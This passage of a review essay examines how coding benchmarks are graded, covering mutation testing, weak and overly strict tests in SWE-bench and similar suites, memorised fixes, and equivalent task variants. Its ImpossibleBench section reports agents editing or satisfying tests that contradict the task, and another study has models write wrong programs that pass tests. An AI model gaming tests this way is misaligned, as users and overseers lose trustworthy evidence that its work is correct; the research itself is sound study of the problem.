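Khatib and colleagues then tested GPT-4 on 50 programs from Less Basic Python Problems, a benchmark whose creators wrote new problems or drew on non-public sources to keep them out of training data. GPT-4's explanations reflected 74 of 150 changes (49.3%), and some again described the standard algorithm. GPT-4 probably hadn't seen these programs, so procedure recall is a better explanation than answer recall.

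GPT-5.2 reflected 85.3% of the same changes. In more than 48% of the cases it detected, it called the change a bug or otherwise indicated that the code was wrong. Khatib and colleagues suggest that it may have been recognising departures from standard algorithms, without much deeper reasoning about the code. If so, the kind of knowledge that misled GPT-4 helped GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 missed 12 of the 50 mutants that deleted, repeated or moved a statement, but only 4 of the 50 with a changed value.

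Planting a fault in a program doesn't make the rest of the code unfamiliar to a model. *An Empirical Study of Foundation Models for Variability-Induced Compilation Errors* (2026), which used planted faults in C programs, notes that a model is less likely to have memorised the faulty version and its answer, but may have seen the surrounding code and similar faults. The version a model remembers may also contain a bug. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) points out that a real bug can spread to copies of a project before anyone fixes it, so training data may contain the buggy code more often than the repaired code.

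To measure the effect of memory, researchers could plant equally difficult faults in programs that a model has seen and in similar ones that it hasn't. Li and Shin, Haroon and colleagues, Daxerer and colleagues, and Khatib and colleagues did not make this comparison, so their results show how well models detect faults but not how much of that ability depends on knowing the original program.

### Writing tests that catch faults

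A model can also detect faults by writing a test suite. It never sees the mutants, so it has to anticipate what might go wrong. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents detailed specifications of 165 open-source command-line applications, but not the code, and asked for a complete test suite for each.

The researchers made an average of 74 mutants per application, each violating a single requirement in the specification. They designed each mutant to fail as few of the existing reference tests as possible, and 73% of the mutants fail exactly one. The reference tests together kill every mutant, so a score of 100% is possible.

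Egashira and colleagues counted a test as valid if it passed on the correct program, and calculated the mutation score from valid tests only. They also asked the agents to write the application itself from the same specification, and ran the reference tests on the result.

| Model | Mutation score | Valid tests | Reference tests passed by the agent's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
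| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

The agents evidently understood most of what the specifications required, since the four strongest wrote mostly valid tests and mostly correct programs. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol a working copy of each application to experiment with raised its share of valid tests to 98.4% but its mutation score to only 38.1%, so uncertainty about the correct output was not the main problem.

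The agents often failed to try the inputs that would have exposed a fault. For example, one application has a search command that accepts several files, and a mutant ignores the second file. Claude Opus 5 wrote a test with two files and killed the mutant. GPT-5.6 Sol used only one file, so the mutant survived. In another case, a test by Claude Opus 5 triggered the fault but didn't detect it. The test asked a program to generate a script for one command-line shell, and the mutant produced a script for a different shell. The test passed because it checked only that the script was long and mentioned certain commands.

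The number of tests also affected the mutation score. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contained, and Claude Opus 5 wrote about 9% fewer. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from the lowest setting tested to the highest increased its mutation score from 31.3% to 46.5%. A low score can therefore reflect how much work an agent does before it stops, as well as its ability.

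Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify, but the scores for writing programs and for writing tests are not directly comparable. A program may handle an unusual input correctly because its general logic covers the case, whereas a test suite gets credit only if one of its tests exposes the fault, and the researchers chose faults that few tests expose. The models may also have scored higher at writing programs because the applications are open source and their code may have been in the training data.

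Tests written by models can also miss much cruder faults. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) included 90 test-writing tasks in a benchmark for coding agents. They ran each agent's tests on the working code, then again after replacing the body of the relevant functions with a stub that does nothing useful. The tests had to pass on the working code and fail on the stubbed version.

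One task used a function that processes incoming email in paperless-ngx, a document management program. The stub just returned 0. GPT-5.4 wrote a test with two messages that had already been processed, so even the correct function had nothing to do. The test checked that the function returned 0, took no action and left both messages in place, so the stub passed too. The reference tests used messages that the function should mark as read, delete or move, so they failed when the stub replaced it.

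GPT-5.4's test would have counted towards code coverage because it called the function. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on coverage. Tests written by models covered 79.3% of the lines in unmodified programs, but their quality dropped substantially once the code changed.

Raghavendra and colleagues call their stub check coarse, and passing it is little evidence that a test suite would catch a subtle fault. They therefore also had a language model judge whether the tests covered everything the task required. The best agent, which used GPT-5.4, met all the conditions on 44% of the test-writing tasks.

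They also looked for signs of memorisation by comparing successful tests with the reference solutions. On average, the two shared only 8% to 11% of their added lines, so the agents were probably not copying the reference tests. However, this comparison would not detect a remembered idea expressed in different code.

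## Could weak grading explain a high score?

Weak grading explains part of a high score on a coding benchmark, but probably not most of it. When researchers strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, about a fifth of the patches that had passed no longer did. Some of the benchmark's tests also reject correct patches, which gives an advantage on those tasks to a model that has memorised the original fix.

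The tests in SWE-bench come from the pull requests (proposed code changes) that fixed the original issues. Each developer wrote tests to confirm that one fix worked. The benchmark uses the same tests to judge fixes from many agents, whose mistakes the developer had no reason to anticipate.

### Strengthening the tests with mutants

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used mutants to find and close gaps in these tests. They started from each issue, its tests and its reference fix, the patch that the project's developers wrote. A language model, GPT-5, did most of the work:

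1. GPT-5 writes extra tests for the issue, including unusual cases.
2. It looks for new tests that depend on incidental details of the reference fix, such as the wording of an error message, and makes them more general. Only tests that the reference fix still passes go forward.
3. An analysis program finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed code or depend on it. GPT-5 writes more tests for any of these lines that no test executes.
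4. GPT-5 makes mutants of the reference fix. Each should contain a subtle fault and still pass the benchmark's original tests.
5. Three language models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves the same as the reference fix.
6. The new tests run on the mutants. If a faulty mutant passes, GPT-5 writes a test to kill it. If an equivalent mutant fails, some test is too strict, and GPT-5 loosens it.

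Equivalent mutants, usually a nuisance, are useful in the last step because they represent correct solutions that look different from the reference fix.

In one issue, the task was to change how Django gives a password to PostgreSQL, a database system. The new code has to put the password in an environment variable, which accepts only text, so the reference fix converts the password to text first. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They failed a new test that used a non-text password. The fault is real but minor, since most passwords are text.

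### How much did scores fall?

Yu, Cao and colleagues used stronger tests to regrade 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The patches came from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). At least one patch failed on 251 of the 500 tasks, and the average score fell by 14.6 percentage points. The table shows the five agents that had ranked highest.

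| Agent | Original tests | Stronger tests | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1st to 5th |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2nd to 1st |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 3rd to 8th |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | 4th to 3rd |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 5th to 6th |

All 30 agents changed rank, but many of them had nearly equal scores, so a small change was enough to reorder them. The old and new rankings still had a correlation of 0.82.

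The size of the fall depends on whether the rejected patches were really wrong. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the new tests by hand and found that those for 53 tasks were too closely tied to the reference fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the figures above. Leaving out the new tests for all 53 tasks still gives 1,683 rejected patches (15%) and an average fall of 11.2 points. They also examined 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but not the unusual ones.

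Most of the fall did not depend on mutants. The first batch of tests from GPT-5 lowered the average score by 10.3 points, and the tests for unexecuted lines brought the fall to 11.3. The mutants added the last 3.3 points and exposed wrong patches on 53 more tasks that the other methods had missed.

A harder benchmark does not necessarily have better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent originally scored only 45.9%, the same method lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points.

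Stronger tests can't filter out recalled answers, however. A model that reproduces the reference fix from memory will pass every new test, because the researchers kept only tests that the reference fix passes. Suppose 100 patches pass the original tests, and 30 of them are recalled and 20 others are wrong. After stronger tests remove the 20 wrong ones, recalled patches make up 30 of the remaining 80, or 37.5% instead of 30%. The new score is a better measure of how many issues the agent resolved, but it doesn't separate recalled fixes from those the agent worked out.

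### An earlier attempt

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had already looked for gaps in the tests without using mutants. They had GPT-4o write new tests and ran them on both the reference fix and the agents' patches. When the results differed, two of the researchers examined the case by hand.

In one task, a function in the plotting library seaborn had to handle missing values in two columns, x and y. In the original test, values were missing from both columns at once. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the resulting columns differed in length. The patch passed that test but failed when only x had a missing value.

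The researchers found 36 tasks with inadequate tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks that overlaps with Verified. Across the two leaderboards, they counted 345 patches that had wrongly passed. Some passed because the program that reads the test results misread log entries that ran over more than one line. Repairing that program exposed 79 wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified, almost as many as the 92 that the new tests exposed.

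Yu, Cao and colleagues applied the UTBoost tests to their own 11,041 patches. The tests rejected only 105 patches and lowered the average score by 0.7 points, but 24 of the 30 agents changed rank, which confirms that their scores were close.

### Faulty programs that pass HumanEval

The tests in older benchmarks are even easier to satisfy. HumanEval and MBPP consist of short Python problems, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem in HumanEval and three in MBPP. EvalPlus extends both, with 80 times as many tests for HumanEval and 35 times as many for MBPP.

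In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) gave language models a problem, its correct solution and its original tests, and asked for a mutant with a subtle fault that would pass those tests. They used EvalPlus to check whether the mutant was really faulty. In their labels, "success" means that the original grader missed the fault. The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, with one mutant per problem.

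| Label | Original tests | EvalPlus tests | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Passes | Fails at least one | 144 | 299 |
| Undetected | Passes | Passes | 9 | 56 |
| Rejected | Fails at least one | Not run | 4 | 2 |
| Invalid | Crashes or runs out of time | Not run | 7 | 21 |
| Total | | | 164 | 378 |

When Gemini 3.1 Pro could see the original tests, it wrote a demonstrably wrong program that passed them for 87.8% of HumanEval problems and 79.1% of MBPP problems. When it could not see the tests, the rates were 12.2% and 23.0%. Of the mutants generated by a conventional mutation tool, 4.4% for HumanEval and 5.7% for MBPP were wrong but passed the tests.

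A mutant that EvalPlus didn't detect could be equivalent to the correct program, or it could have a real fault that EvalPlus missed. One of the researchers examined all 65 undetected mutants and judged 49 faulty, nine equivalent and seven dependent on something the problem left unclear. For example, one HumanEval problem asks how often a piece of text occurs within another, but even EvalPlus has no test with an empty piece of text. With the 49 faulty mutants added, the share of problems where a wrong program passes rises to about 92% for HumanEval and 90% for MBPP.

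These percentages show how many problems have a gap that a determined search can find, not how many passing programs in ordinary evaluations are wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro could see the tests and was searching for gaps, whereas a model trying to solve the problem may rarely make the mistake that the tests miss. SWE-ABS better shows how often weak tests matter in practice, because it re-marked patches from agents that were trying to fix the issue.

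*Veritas* (2026) describes a cruder test of DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. In 36 of 106 tasks, the official checks gave full marks to the reference patch with one piece removed. Unless that piece was unnecessary, the checks for those tasks accept incomplete work.

### Graders that overlook extra changes

Some benchmarks test agents on errands and office work in software rather than on programming. Their graders inspect the result, such as the records the agent leaves in a database. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) applied mutation testing to two of these graders. The "program" was a correct sequence of actions, and each mutant left out some of the work, entered a wrong value or did something nobody had requested. A separate check of the stored data showed whether the mutant had produced a wrong result.

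Both graders were good at rejecting missing and incorrect work. AppWorld's grader rejected all 168 such mutants. WorkArena's rejected 84 of 93, and the other nine were harmless because the field each left blank already had the right value.

Unrequested changes were harder to catch. One AppWorld task is to request money from each coworker who hasn't paid for a dinner. The correct run sends three requests, but a mutant that sent one of them twice also passed. Abrich confirmed six such errors among 48 tasks, all in tasks from two of the 16 templates. When WorkArena's grader ran only once, after the agent submitted the form, it passed all 36 forms in which a mutant had filled in an extra field. Running it after every entry caught many of these, but not all.

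Abrich wrote the mutants by hand after reading the graders' code, so the numbers don't show how common these gaps are. The gaps may not have inflated any agent's score, either. When Abrich added a check for duplicates and regraded 13 earlier agent runs that had passed the affected AppWorld tasks, all 13 passed again.

### Tests that contradict the task

A wrong patch can pass weak tests by accident. ImpossibleBench, whose altered tests contradict the task description, shows how often models satisfy the tests at the expense of the task. Zhong and colleagues used two kinds of mutation:

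- A one-off mutation changes one expected value.
- A conflicting mutation keeps the original test and adds a second one that expects a different result from the same input, so that the program would have to return, say, both 4 and 5.

A language model wrote the mutations. For the 349 SWE-bench tasks, the researchers checked that both the reference fix and the unmodified code failed the altered tests. They had no standard solutions for the 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles, so they couldn't check those the same way. Agents could see and edit the tests and had up to ten attempts. The researchers told them not to change the tests and to stop if the tests were wrong, so the ideal pass rate is 0%.

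GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a one-off mutation, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one. On the SWE-bench tasks with a conflicting mutation, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. These models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current models.

The instructions greatly affected pass rates. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed 92% when the prompt told it to follow the description and pass all the tests, but 1% when told to stop and explain any faulty test. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, giving models a formal way to stop and ask for human help lowered GPT-5's pass rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

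An agent that passes may not have meant to violate the description. With a one-off mutation, it might have trusted the test over the description as a guide to what the user wants. That explanation is less plausible with a conflicting mutation, since no ordinary program can satisfy both tests.

We can infer little from the high pass rates about ordinary SWE-bench scores, because agents never see the tests there. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, pass rates on the impossible tasks fell almost to zero. Deliberate exploitation is a more plausible explanation for a high score when agents can read or edit a benchmark's tests.

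### Tests that reject correct patches

Graders can also be too strict, which lowers scores. The audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covered 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One issue asked pylint, a program that checks Python code, to include type information in its diagrams. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a correct patch that used another name failed.
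- In 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description didn't mention. One pull request had fixed three problems with a mathematical function. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.
- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

Because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If none of them were solvable from the description alone, a perfect model with no memory of the fixes would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

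*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) searched all 500 tasks for overly strict tests. Two language models read each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both predicted that the tests would reject some reasonable correct fix. They flagged 117 tasks (23%). On a separate set of tasks with known labels, they caught 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. On average, the top 30 agents solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

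Aggarwal and Hu then had a language model loosen the flagged tests and re-marked 2,186 patches that had failed them. Of these, 61% passed, enough to raise each agent's score by 7 to 12 points. Some of those patches may still be wrong, since a looser test also lets more faults through. When they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

The stronger tests in SWE-ABS lowered scores by an average of 14.6 points, so the two kinds of error partly cancel out. Neither study corrected both, and the true scores could be closer to the original ones than either study suggests. But even when the errors cancel in the total, some wrong patches still pass and some correct ones still fail.

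OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space while its hidden test expected two.

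### How faulty tests reward recall

If a test requires a name that the description doesn't give, reasoning about the bug may not be enough to pass. A model could guess the name, infer it from similar code, or remember it from the original fix or later versions of the project.

OpenAI saw this with GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one Django issue required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 noted that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and decided to implement it. OpenAI traces this knowledge to Django's release notes. The model may therefore have recalled a fact about Django without remembering the benchmark task or its patch, but the effect on its score was the same.

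Models also remember some of the patches themselves. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 rounds, varying its approach to draw out details. Because GPT-5 had the answers, a second model checked that it hadn't given too much away in the strongest cases. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced the code change from an original fix after receiving short hints. Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a task's identifier. OpenAI published selected examples but no overall rate, so it's unclear how often models recall fixes.

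Recall can raise a model's score when tests are strict. Suppose two models can each fix 90% of the bugs in a benchmark, but 16% of the tasks require an unstated detail that nobody could guess. A model that remembers none of these details can pass only the other 84% of tasks, so it scores 0.84 × 0.9, or 75.6%. A model that remembers half of them gains another 0.08 × 0.9 and scores 82.8%, about 7 points higher, although it is no better at fixing bugs.

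Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured this dependence on SWE-Milestone, a benchmark in which agents make a series of changes to a project. In 25 of 98 milestones, at least one test relied on a name or file path that the agent could not infer. Groups of tests with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar groups without one. Removing the affected tests shifted scores in favour of agents that had been less likely to reproduce the project's original names, but changed the overall ranking little.

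The problem also depends on how people build a benchmark. Ding examined four more benchmarks and found such gaps in a third or more of the tasks when the descriptions came from release notes or language-model summaries. Almost no tasks had them when the creators had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests.

Strict tests may also explain some of the drop in scores when researchers disguise a repository. An agent that no longer recognises Django has less reason to think of a parameter called `edit_only`. It could understand the bug as well as before and write a patch that works, but still fail because the original test requires a name it could only know from memory.

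## When are two versions of a task equivalent?

Two versions of a program can run identically and still not make equivalent tasks, as with the disguised copy of Django. Researchers often call such versions "semantically equivalent", which can mean that the programs behave the same, that a reader gets the same information from both, or that both tasks are equally hard. No algorithm can decide even the first of these for every pair of programs, and the other two depend on who is reading.

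### Why no algorithm can always tell

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. An algorithm that always recognised equivalent mutants could be used to solve it, so no such algorithm can exist.

To see why, take any program P and any input x, and write this function:

```
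def original(n):
    if stops_within(P, x, n):
        return 0
    return 0
```

Here `stops_within` runs P on x for at most n steps and reports whether it stopped. That is easy to program and always finishes. Now make a mutant by changing the first `return 0` to `return 1`. There are two possibilities:

- P stops on x, say after 500 steps. The mutant then returns 1 whenever n is at least 500, so a test with n = 500 kills it.
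- P never stops on x. The mutant then never reaches `return 1`, and it is equivalent to the original.

Anyone who could tell whether the mutant is equivalent would therefore know whether P stops on x. The same construction works for every P and x, so a general test for equivalence would contradict Turing's result, even if it only had to compare functions that differ by a single digit.

Testing can show only that the mutant is not equivalent. If P stops, trying n = 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually kill the mutant. But if the mutant has survived a million tests, the tester still doesn't know whether it is equivalent or the next test will kill it.

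The proof rules out only a method that works for every pair of programs. Many individual pairs are easy to check, such as two programs that differ only in a comment.

### How engineers identify equivalent mutants

One safe method is to compare compiled programs. A compiler translates source code into machine code and usually simplifies it, for example by removing statements that have no effect. In *Trivial Compiler Equivalence*, Papadakis, Jia and colleagues compiled each mutant and declared it equivalent if its machine code was identical to the original's. Identical machine code behaves identically, so this method never discards a mutant that a test could kill. But equivalent programs often compile to different machine code, and the method misses those. On 18 programs where researchers had found 990 equivalent mutants by hand, it detected about 30% of them.

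People can examine the rest, but this is slow. In *(Un-)Covering Equivalent Mutants*, Schuler and Zeller (2010) classified 140 mutants from seven Java programs and needed about 15 minutes for each. About 45% of the mutants that the tests had missed were equivalent.

Engineers can save time by inspecting only a sample of the surviving mutants. Suppose tests kill 800 of 1,000 mutants, and 45% of the sampled survivors are equivalent. Then about 90 of the 200 survivors are equivalent, and the estimated mutation score is 800/(1,000 − 90), or 88%, instead of 80%.

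People also make mistakes when judging equivalence. Papadakis and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment with 25 equivalent and 25 killable mutants, in which testers judged correctly about 80% of the time. They mistook equivalent mutants for killable ones in 12% of cases and killable mutants for equivalent ones in 8%.

More recent evidence comes from Code Defenders, a game in which attackers plant faults in a program and defenders write tests to catch them. A defender can claim that a surviving mutant is equivalent, and the attacker must then write a test that kills it or lose the points. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants*, Straubinger, Degenhart and Fraser (2024) studied 18,223 mutants that players had created in university software testing courses. Fewer than 10% were equivalent, but nearly two thirds of the players could not identify equivalent mutants accurately.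 An attacker may also give up on a mutant that a better test would have killed, so a lost challenge doesn't prove that the mutant is equivalent.

Language models are a faster alternative. Shu and colleagues evaluated them on 3,302 Java and 1,088 C mutants that researchers had already labelled, using half for training and half for testing. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R). For equivalent mutants, P is the share of mutants labelled equivalent by the method that are equivalent, and R is the share of equivalent mutants that the method finds. They calculated the score for non-equivalent mutants in the same way and averaged the two.

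| Method | Java | C |
|---|---|---|
| Answering "not equivalent" every time (calculated from the mix of mutants) | 45.9% | 14.3% |
| Best compiler comparison | 50.8% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4, with no examples | 53.6% | 19.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained on the task | 82.3% | 88.8% |
| Best model overall, trained on the task | 86.6% | 91.6% |

GPT-4 did only slightly better than a method that always answers "not equivalent". That method scores especially badly on the C mutants because 83% of them are equivalent, compared with 15% of the Java mutants. The researchers used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and told it to answer only yes or no, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The compiler's scores are also misleadingly low, because Shu and colleagues counted every pair that failed to compile as an error.

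The best models were UniXCoder for Java and CodeT5+ for C, both much smaller than GPT-4. Their scores may be somewhat too high, because the researchers divided the mutants at random, which would have put mutants of the same few programs in both the training and the test data. The models could do worse on unfamiliar programs.

In SWE-ABS, three language models voted on whether each mutant was equivalent. When Yu and colleagues classified 100 mutants by hand, they agreed with the models on 98. They don't report how many of the 100 were equivalent, which makes the figure hard to interpret. If only five were, models that always answered "not equivalent" would have agreed with them on 95.

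One of their examples shows why two versions need to be checked even when they were meant to differ. The researchers asked GPT-5 for a subtly wrong version of a fix to the plotting library matplotlib, and told it not to change only comments. GPT-5's explanation described a change to how the library turns grid lines on, but its patch contained exactly the same instructions as the reference fix and differed only in a missing comment.

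### When equivalence is the measuring instrument

Equivalent mutants are a nuisance in mutation testing, but a benchmark experiment needs its variants to be equivalent to the original tasks. The experimenter marks each variant with the original answer key or tests, and treats a lower score as a sign that something is wrong with the model. If the variant's correct answer has changed, the lower score is a false alarm.

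Even a few faulty variants can distort a benchmark score. Suppose a model solves 80% of a benchmark's tasks and would do equally well on any fair rewording. If rewording accidentally changes the correct answer to 5% of the tasks, the model will be marked wrong on those even when it solves them. Its score falls to 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. GPT-4o's score on rewritten Java bugs also fell by 4 points in De Koning and colleagues' experiment. Their variants may have been sound, but a fall that small is evidence about the model only if very few variants are faulty.

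Discarding a good variant is therefore better than keeping a bad one. Compiler comparison suits this purpose well because its only errors are rejections of equivalent variants, but it can show equivalence only when the changes disappear during compilation. In C, such changes normally include adding comments and renaming local variables.

Benchmark designers can start with a rule that preserves behaviour, such as turning a `for` loop into the corresponding `while` loop, and apply it everywhere, whereas mutation testers have to deal with whatever mutants their tools produce. Designers therefore don't need an algorithm that can decide whether any two programs are equivalent, so bugs in the software that applies the rule are a greater danger than undecidability.

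Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, learned how common such bugs are when they tried to reuse other researchers' work. They collected 94 transformations from 28 publications, all supposed to leave a program's meaning unchanged. Code was available for only 19 of the publications. They selected four of these that suited C and C++ programs, which gave them 39 transformations to try on functions from open-source projects. They inspected up to 20 results from each transformation and rejected it if they found a single error, which ruled out 23 of the 39.

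One faulty transformation moved the declaration of a variable into a loop. This simplified version shows the problem:

```
// before
int i;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) read(i);
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) print(i);

// after
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) read(i);
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) print(i);
```

In the new version, `i` exists only inside the first loop, so the second loop refers to an undefined variable. The transformation works on functions with one loop, and its designers may never have tried it on a function with two. Another tool, which renames variables, did not handle functions that contain assembly code, a low-level language that C programs sometimes include.

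The result shows that a transformation which worked in one study needs checking again before anyone uses it on another benchmark. It doesn't mean that 59% of published variants are faulty. One bad result was enough for rejection, and Hort and colleagues applied the transformations to code that the transformations' designers had not necessarily planned for.

A compiler would catch the error in the loop example, and a project's tests catch many others. SchrodingerRepo relied on such tests to validate its reordered and rewritten code. But tests cover only some inputs. In another example from SWE-ABS, the task was to make the astronomy library astropy accept commands in lower case as well as capitals. Its data files can use the word "NO" to mark a missing value. The reference fix recognises the word in any mix of upper and lower case, but a mutant recognises only "NO" and "no". The existing tests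 used only those two spellings, so both versions passed, although the mutant fails on "No".

### Behaviour, information and difficulty

Even a perfect test of behaviour would not establish that two tasks are equivalent. Three relations need separating:

- Two programs have the same behaviour if they produce the same results on every input. For a question in words, the counterpart is having the same correct answer.
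- Two versions give the same information if a reader can learn the same things from both, including from names and comments that have no effect when the program runs.
- Two versions have the same difficulty for a particular solver if the solver would be equally likely to succeed on either without having seen them before.

Two versions can be equivalent in some of these ways and not others. When Guan and colleagues replaced 5 with 7 − 2 in a program, it behaved the same way and a reader could still learn everything the original revealed, but predicting the output took more work. Changing the number of people at a table from ten to twelve changes the answer but leaves the difficulty about the same.

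The table applies the three relations to some harder cases.

| Change | Behaviour or correct answer | Information | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total` becomes `sum` | Same | Nearly the same | Nearly the same |
| `total` becomes `v1` | Same | Loses a hint | Higher if the solver needs the hint |
| `is_odd` becomes `is_even` | Same when run, but the answer may change | Gains a false hint | Usually higher |
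| Someone adds code that never runs | Same | Same, with more to read | Higher if the code is hard to dismiss |
| Someone translates a question into Chinese | Same if the translation is accurate | Nearly the same | Depends on the solver's Chinese |
| A question about voting age gains the words "In the United States" | Different | Gains a country | Probably lower |

Renaming can alter a program's behaviour if the software doing it misses something, even though it seems the safest of these changes. In Python, a function call can name a parameter, as in `draw(width=5)`, so renaming `width` inside the function without changing the call will break the program. The new name can also clash with an existing one. Renaming a variable to `sum`, for instance, could break a program that uses Python's built-in function of that name.

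Misleading names raise a subtler problem. This function correctly reports whether a whole number is odd:

```
def is_odd(n):
    return n % 2 == 1
```

Suppose we take a function that returns `True` for 3 and rename it `is_even` throughout the program. The program runs as before, and a model asked what the function returns for 3 should still answer `True`. But if the task is to find a bug, the correct answer changes. The original has no bug, but any reasonable programmer would say the renamed version does, because a function called `is_even` should not return `True` for 3. The name was the only evidence of what the function was meant to do. A misleading comment can have the same effect. Haroon and colleagues reduced this problem by giving models a separate specification, which a careful reader could trust over the comments.

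Dead code never runs, so it can't affect a program's output, but deciding whether code is dead can be as hard as deciding whether two programs are equivalent. In the halting example, the line `return 1` is dead exactly when P never stops. Benchmark designers avoid the problem by using conditions that are plainly false, such as `if 1 > 2`. A competent reader can skip these at once, so they lengthen the program without making it much harder to understand. A less obvious condition would hide the original program better, but it would also give the model a new problem to solve.

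How much harder dead code makes a task depends on the solver and the program. Dead code barely affected the recent models that Daxerer and colleagues tested on short programs, but it badly hurt the performance of the mostly older models that Haroon and colleagues tested on longer ones.

Whether a translated task is equivalent to the original also depends on the solver. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking*, tested ten fairly small models that showed no sign of having been trained on the benchmarks in the study. Translating MMLU's questions and answer choices into Chinese changed whether a model's answer was right in 24% of cases. Synonyms and typing errors each did so in about 7%. The models had probably not memorised the questions, so recall is unlikely to explain these changes. Weaker Chinese or inaccurate translations could account for many of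 the changes caused by translation.

The change to the voting question came from a strategy called MPA, which combines six kinds of rewriting. The original question, from TruthfulQA, was "At what age can you vote?", which has no single answer because the voting age varies between countries. MPA added background about elections and limited the question to the United States, where the voting age is 18. Sun and colleagues measured MPA's fidelity, the share of questions on which an uncontaminated model gets the same mark before and after the change. On another benchmark, MMLU, it was only 0.686.

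Sun and colleagues point out that the original answer is now wrong. If an experimenter kept the old answer key, a model that read the new question carefully would fail, while one that simply repeated the old answer, which is the behaviour the variant was supposed to expose, would pass. An American reviewer could easily miss the mistake, because the added words state something the reviewer had already assumed.

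The kind of equivalence an experimenter needs depends on the conclusion they want to draw. If both versions have the same correct answer, the experimenter can reuse the answer key, and a lower score on the variant is enough to show that the model is less reliable than its original score suggests. Attributing the drop to the model being unable to recall a memorised solution also requires that the variant be no harder than the original for a model that has seen neither.

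### Should variants look natural?

Some researchers, including De Koning and colleagues, use only variants that look like code a person might write. Strange code can mislead a model even if it isn't recalling a solution, as double negatives seem to have done in Daxerer and colleagues' experiment. A human reviewer might take `not (not (x > 0))` for a mistake. Results on such code may also poorly predict how a model will do in ordinary work.

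But a competent reader should arguably be able to cope with unusual code. The expression `not (not (x > 0))` means the same as `x > 0`, and anyone who understands the word `not` can work that out. Programmers do encounter strange code in old systems, in the output of automatic tools, and in malicious programs written to hide what they do. A model that can read only conventional code has a weakness, even if it has memorised nothing.

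This is a good reason to include unnatural code in a test of how well models read programs. But a model may fail on unnatural code without ever having seen the original, so an experimenter testing for memorisation would again need held-out tasks for comparison.

Experimenters can't use the model's failures to decide which variants are unnatural, whatever the purpose. If they excluded every variant the model failed on, no variant could reveal a weakness. De Koning and colleagues avoided this circularity by relying on people's ratings from earlier research. Experimenters could also count how often a construction appears in real projects.

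Restricting variants to natural ones also has a drawback, because a gentle rewrite may leave the original recognisable. This may be one reason why synonyms alone lowered performance so little in De Koning and colleagues' study.

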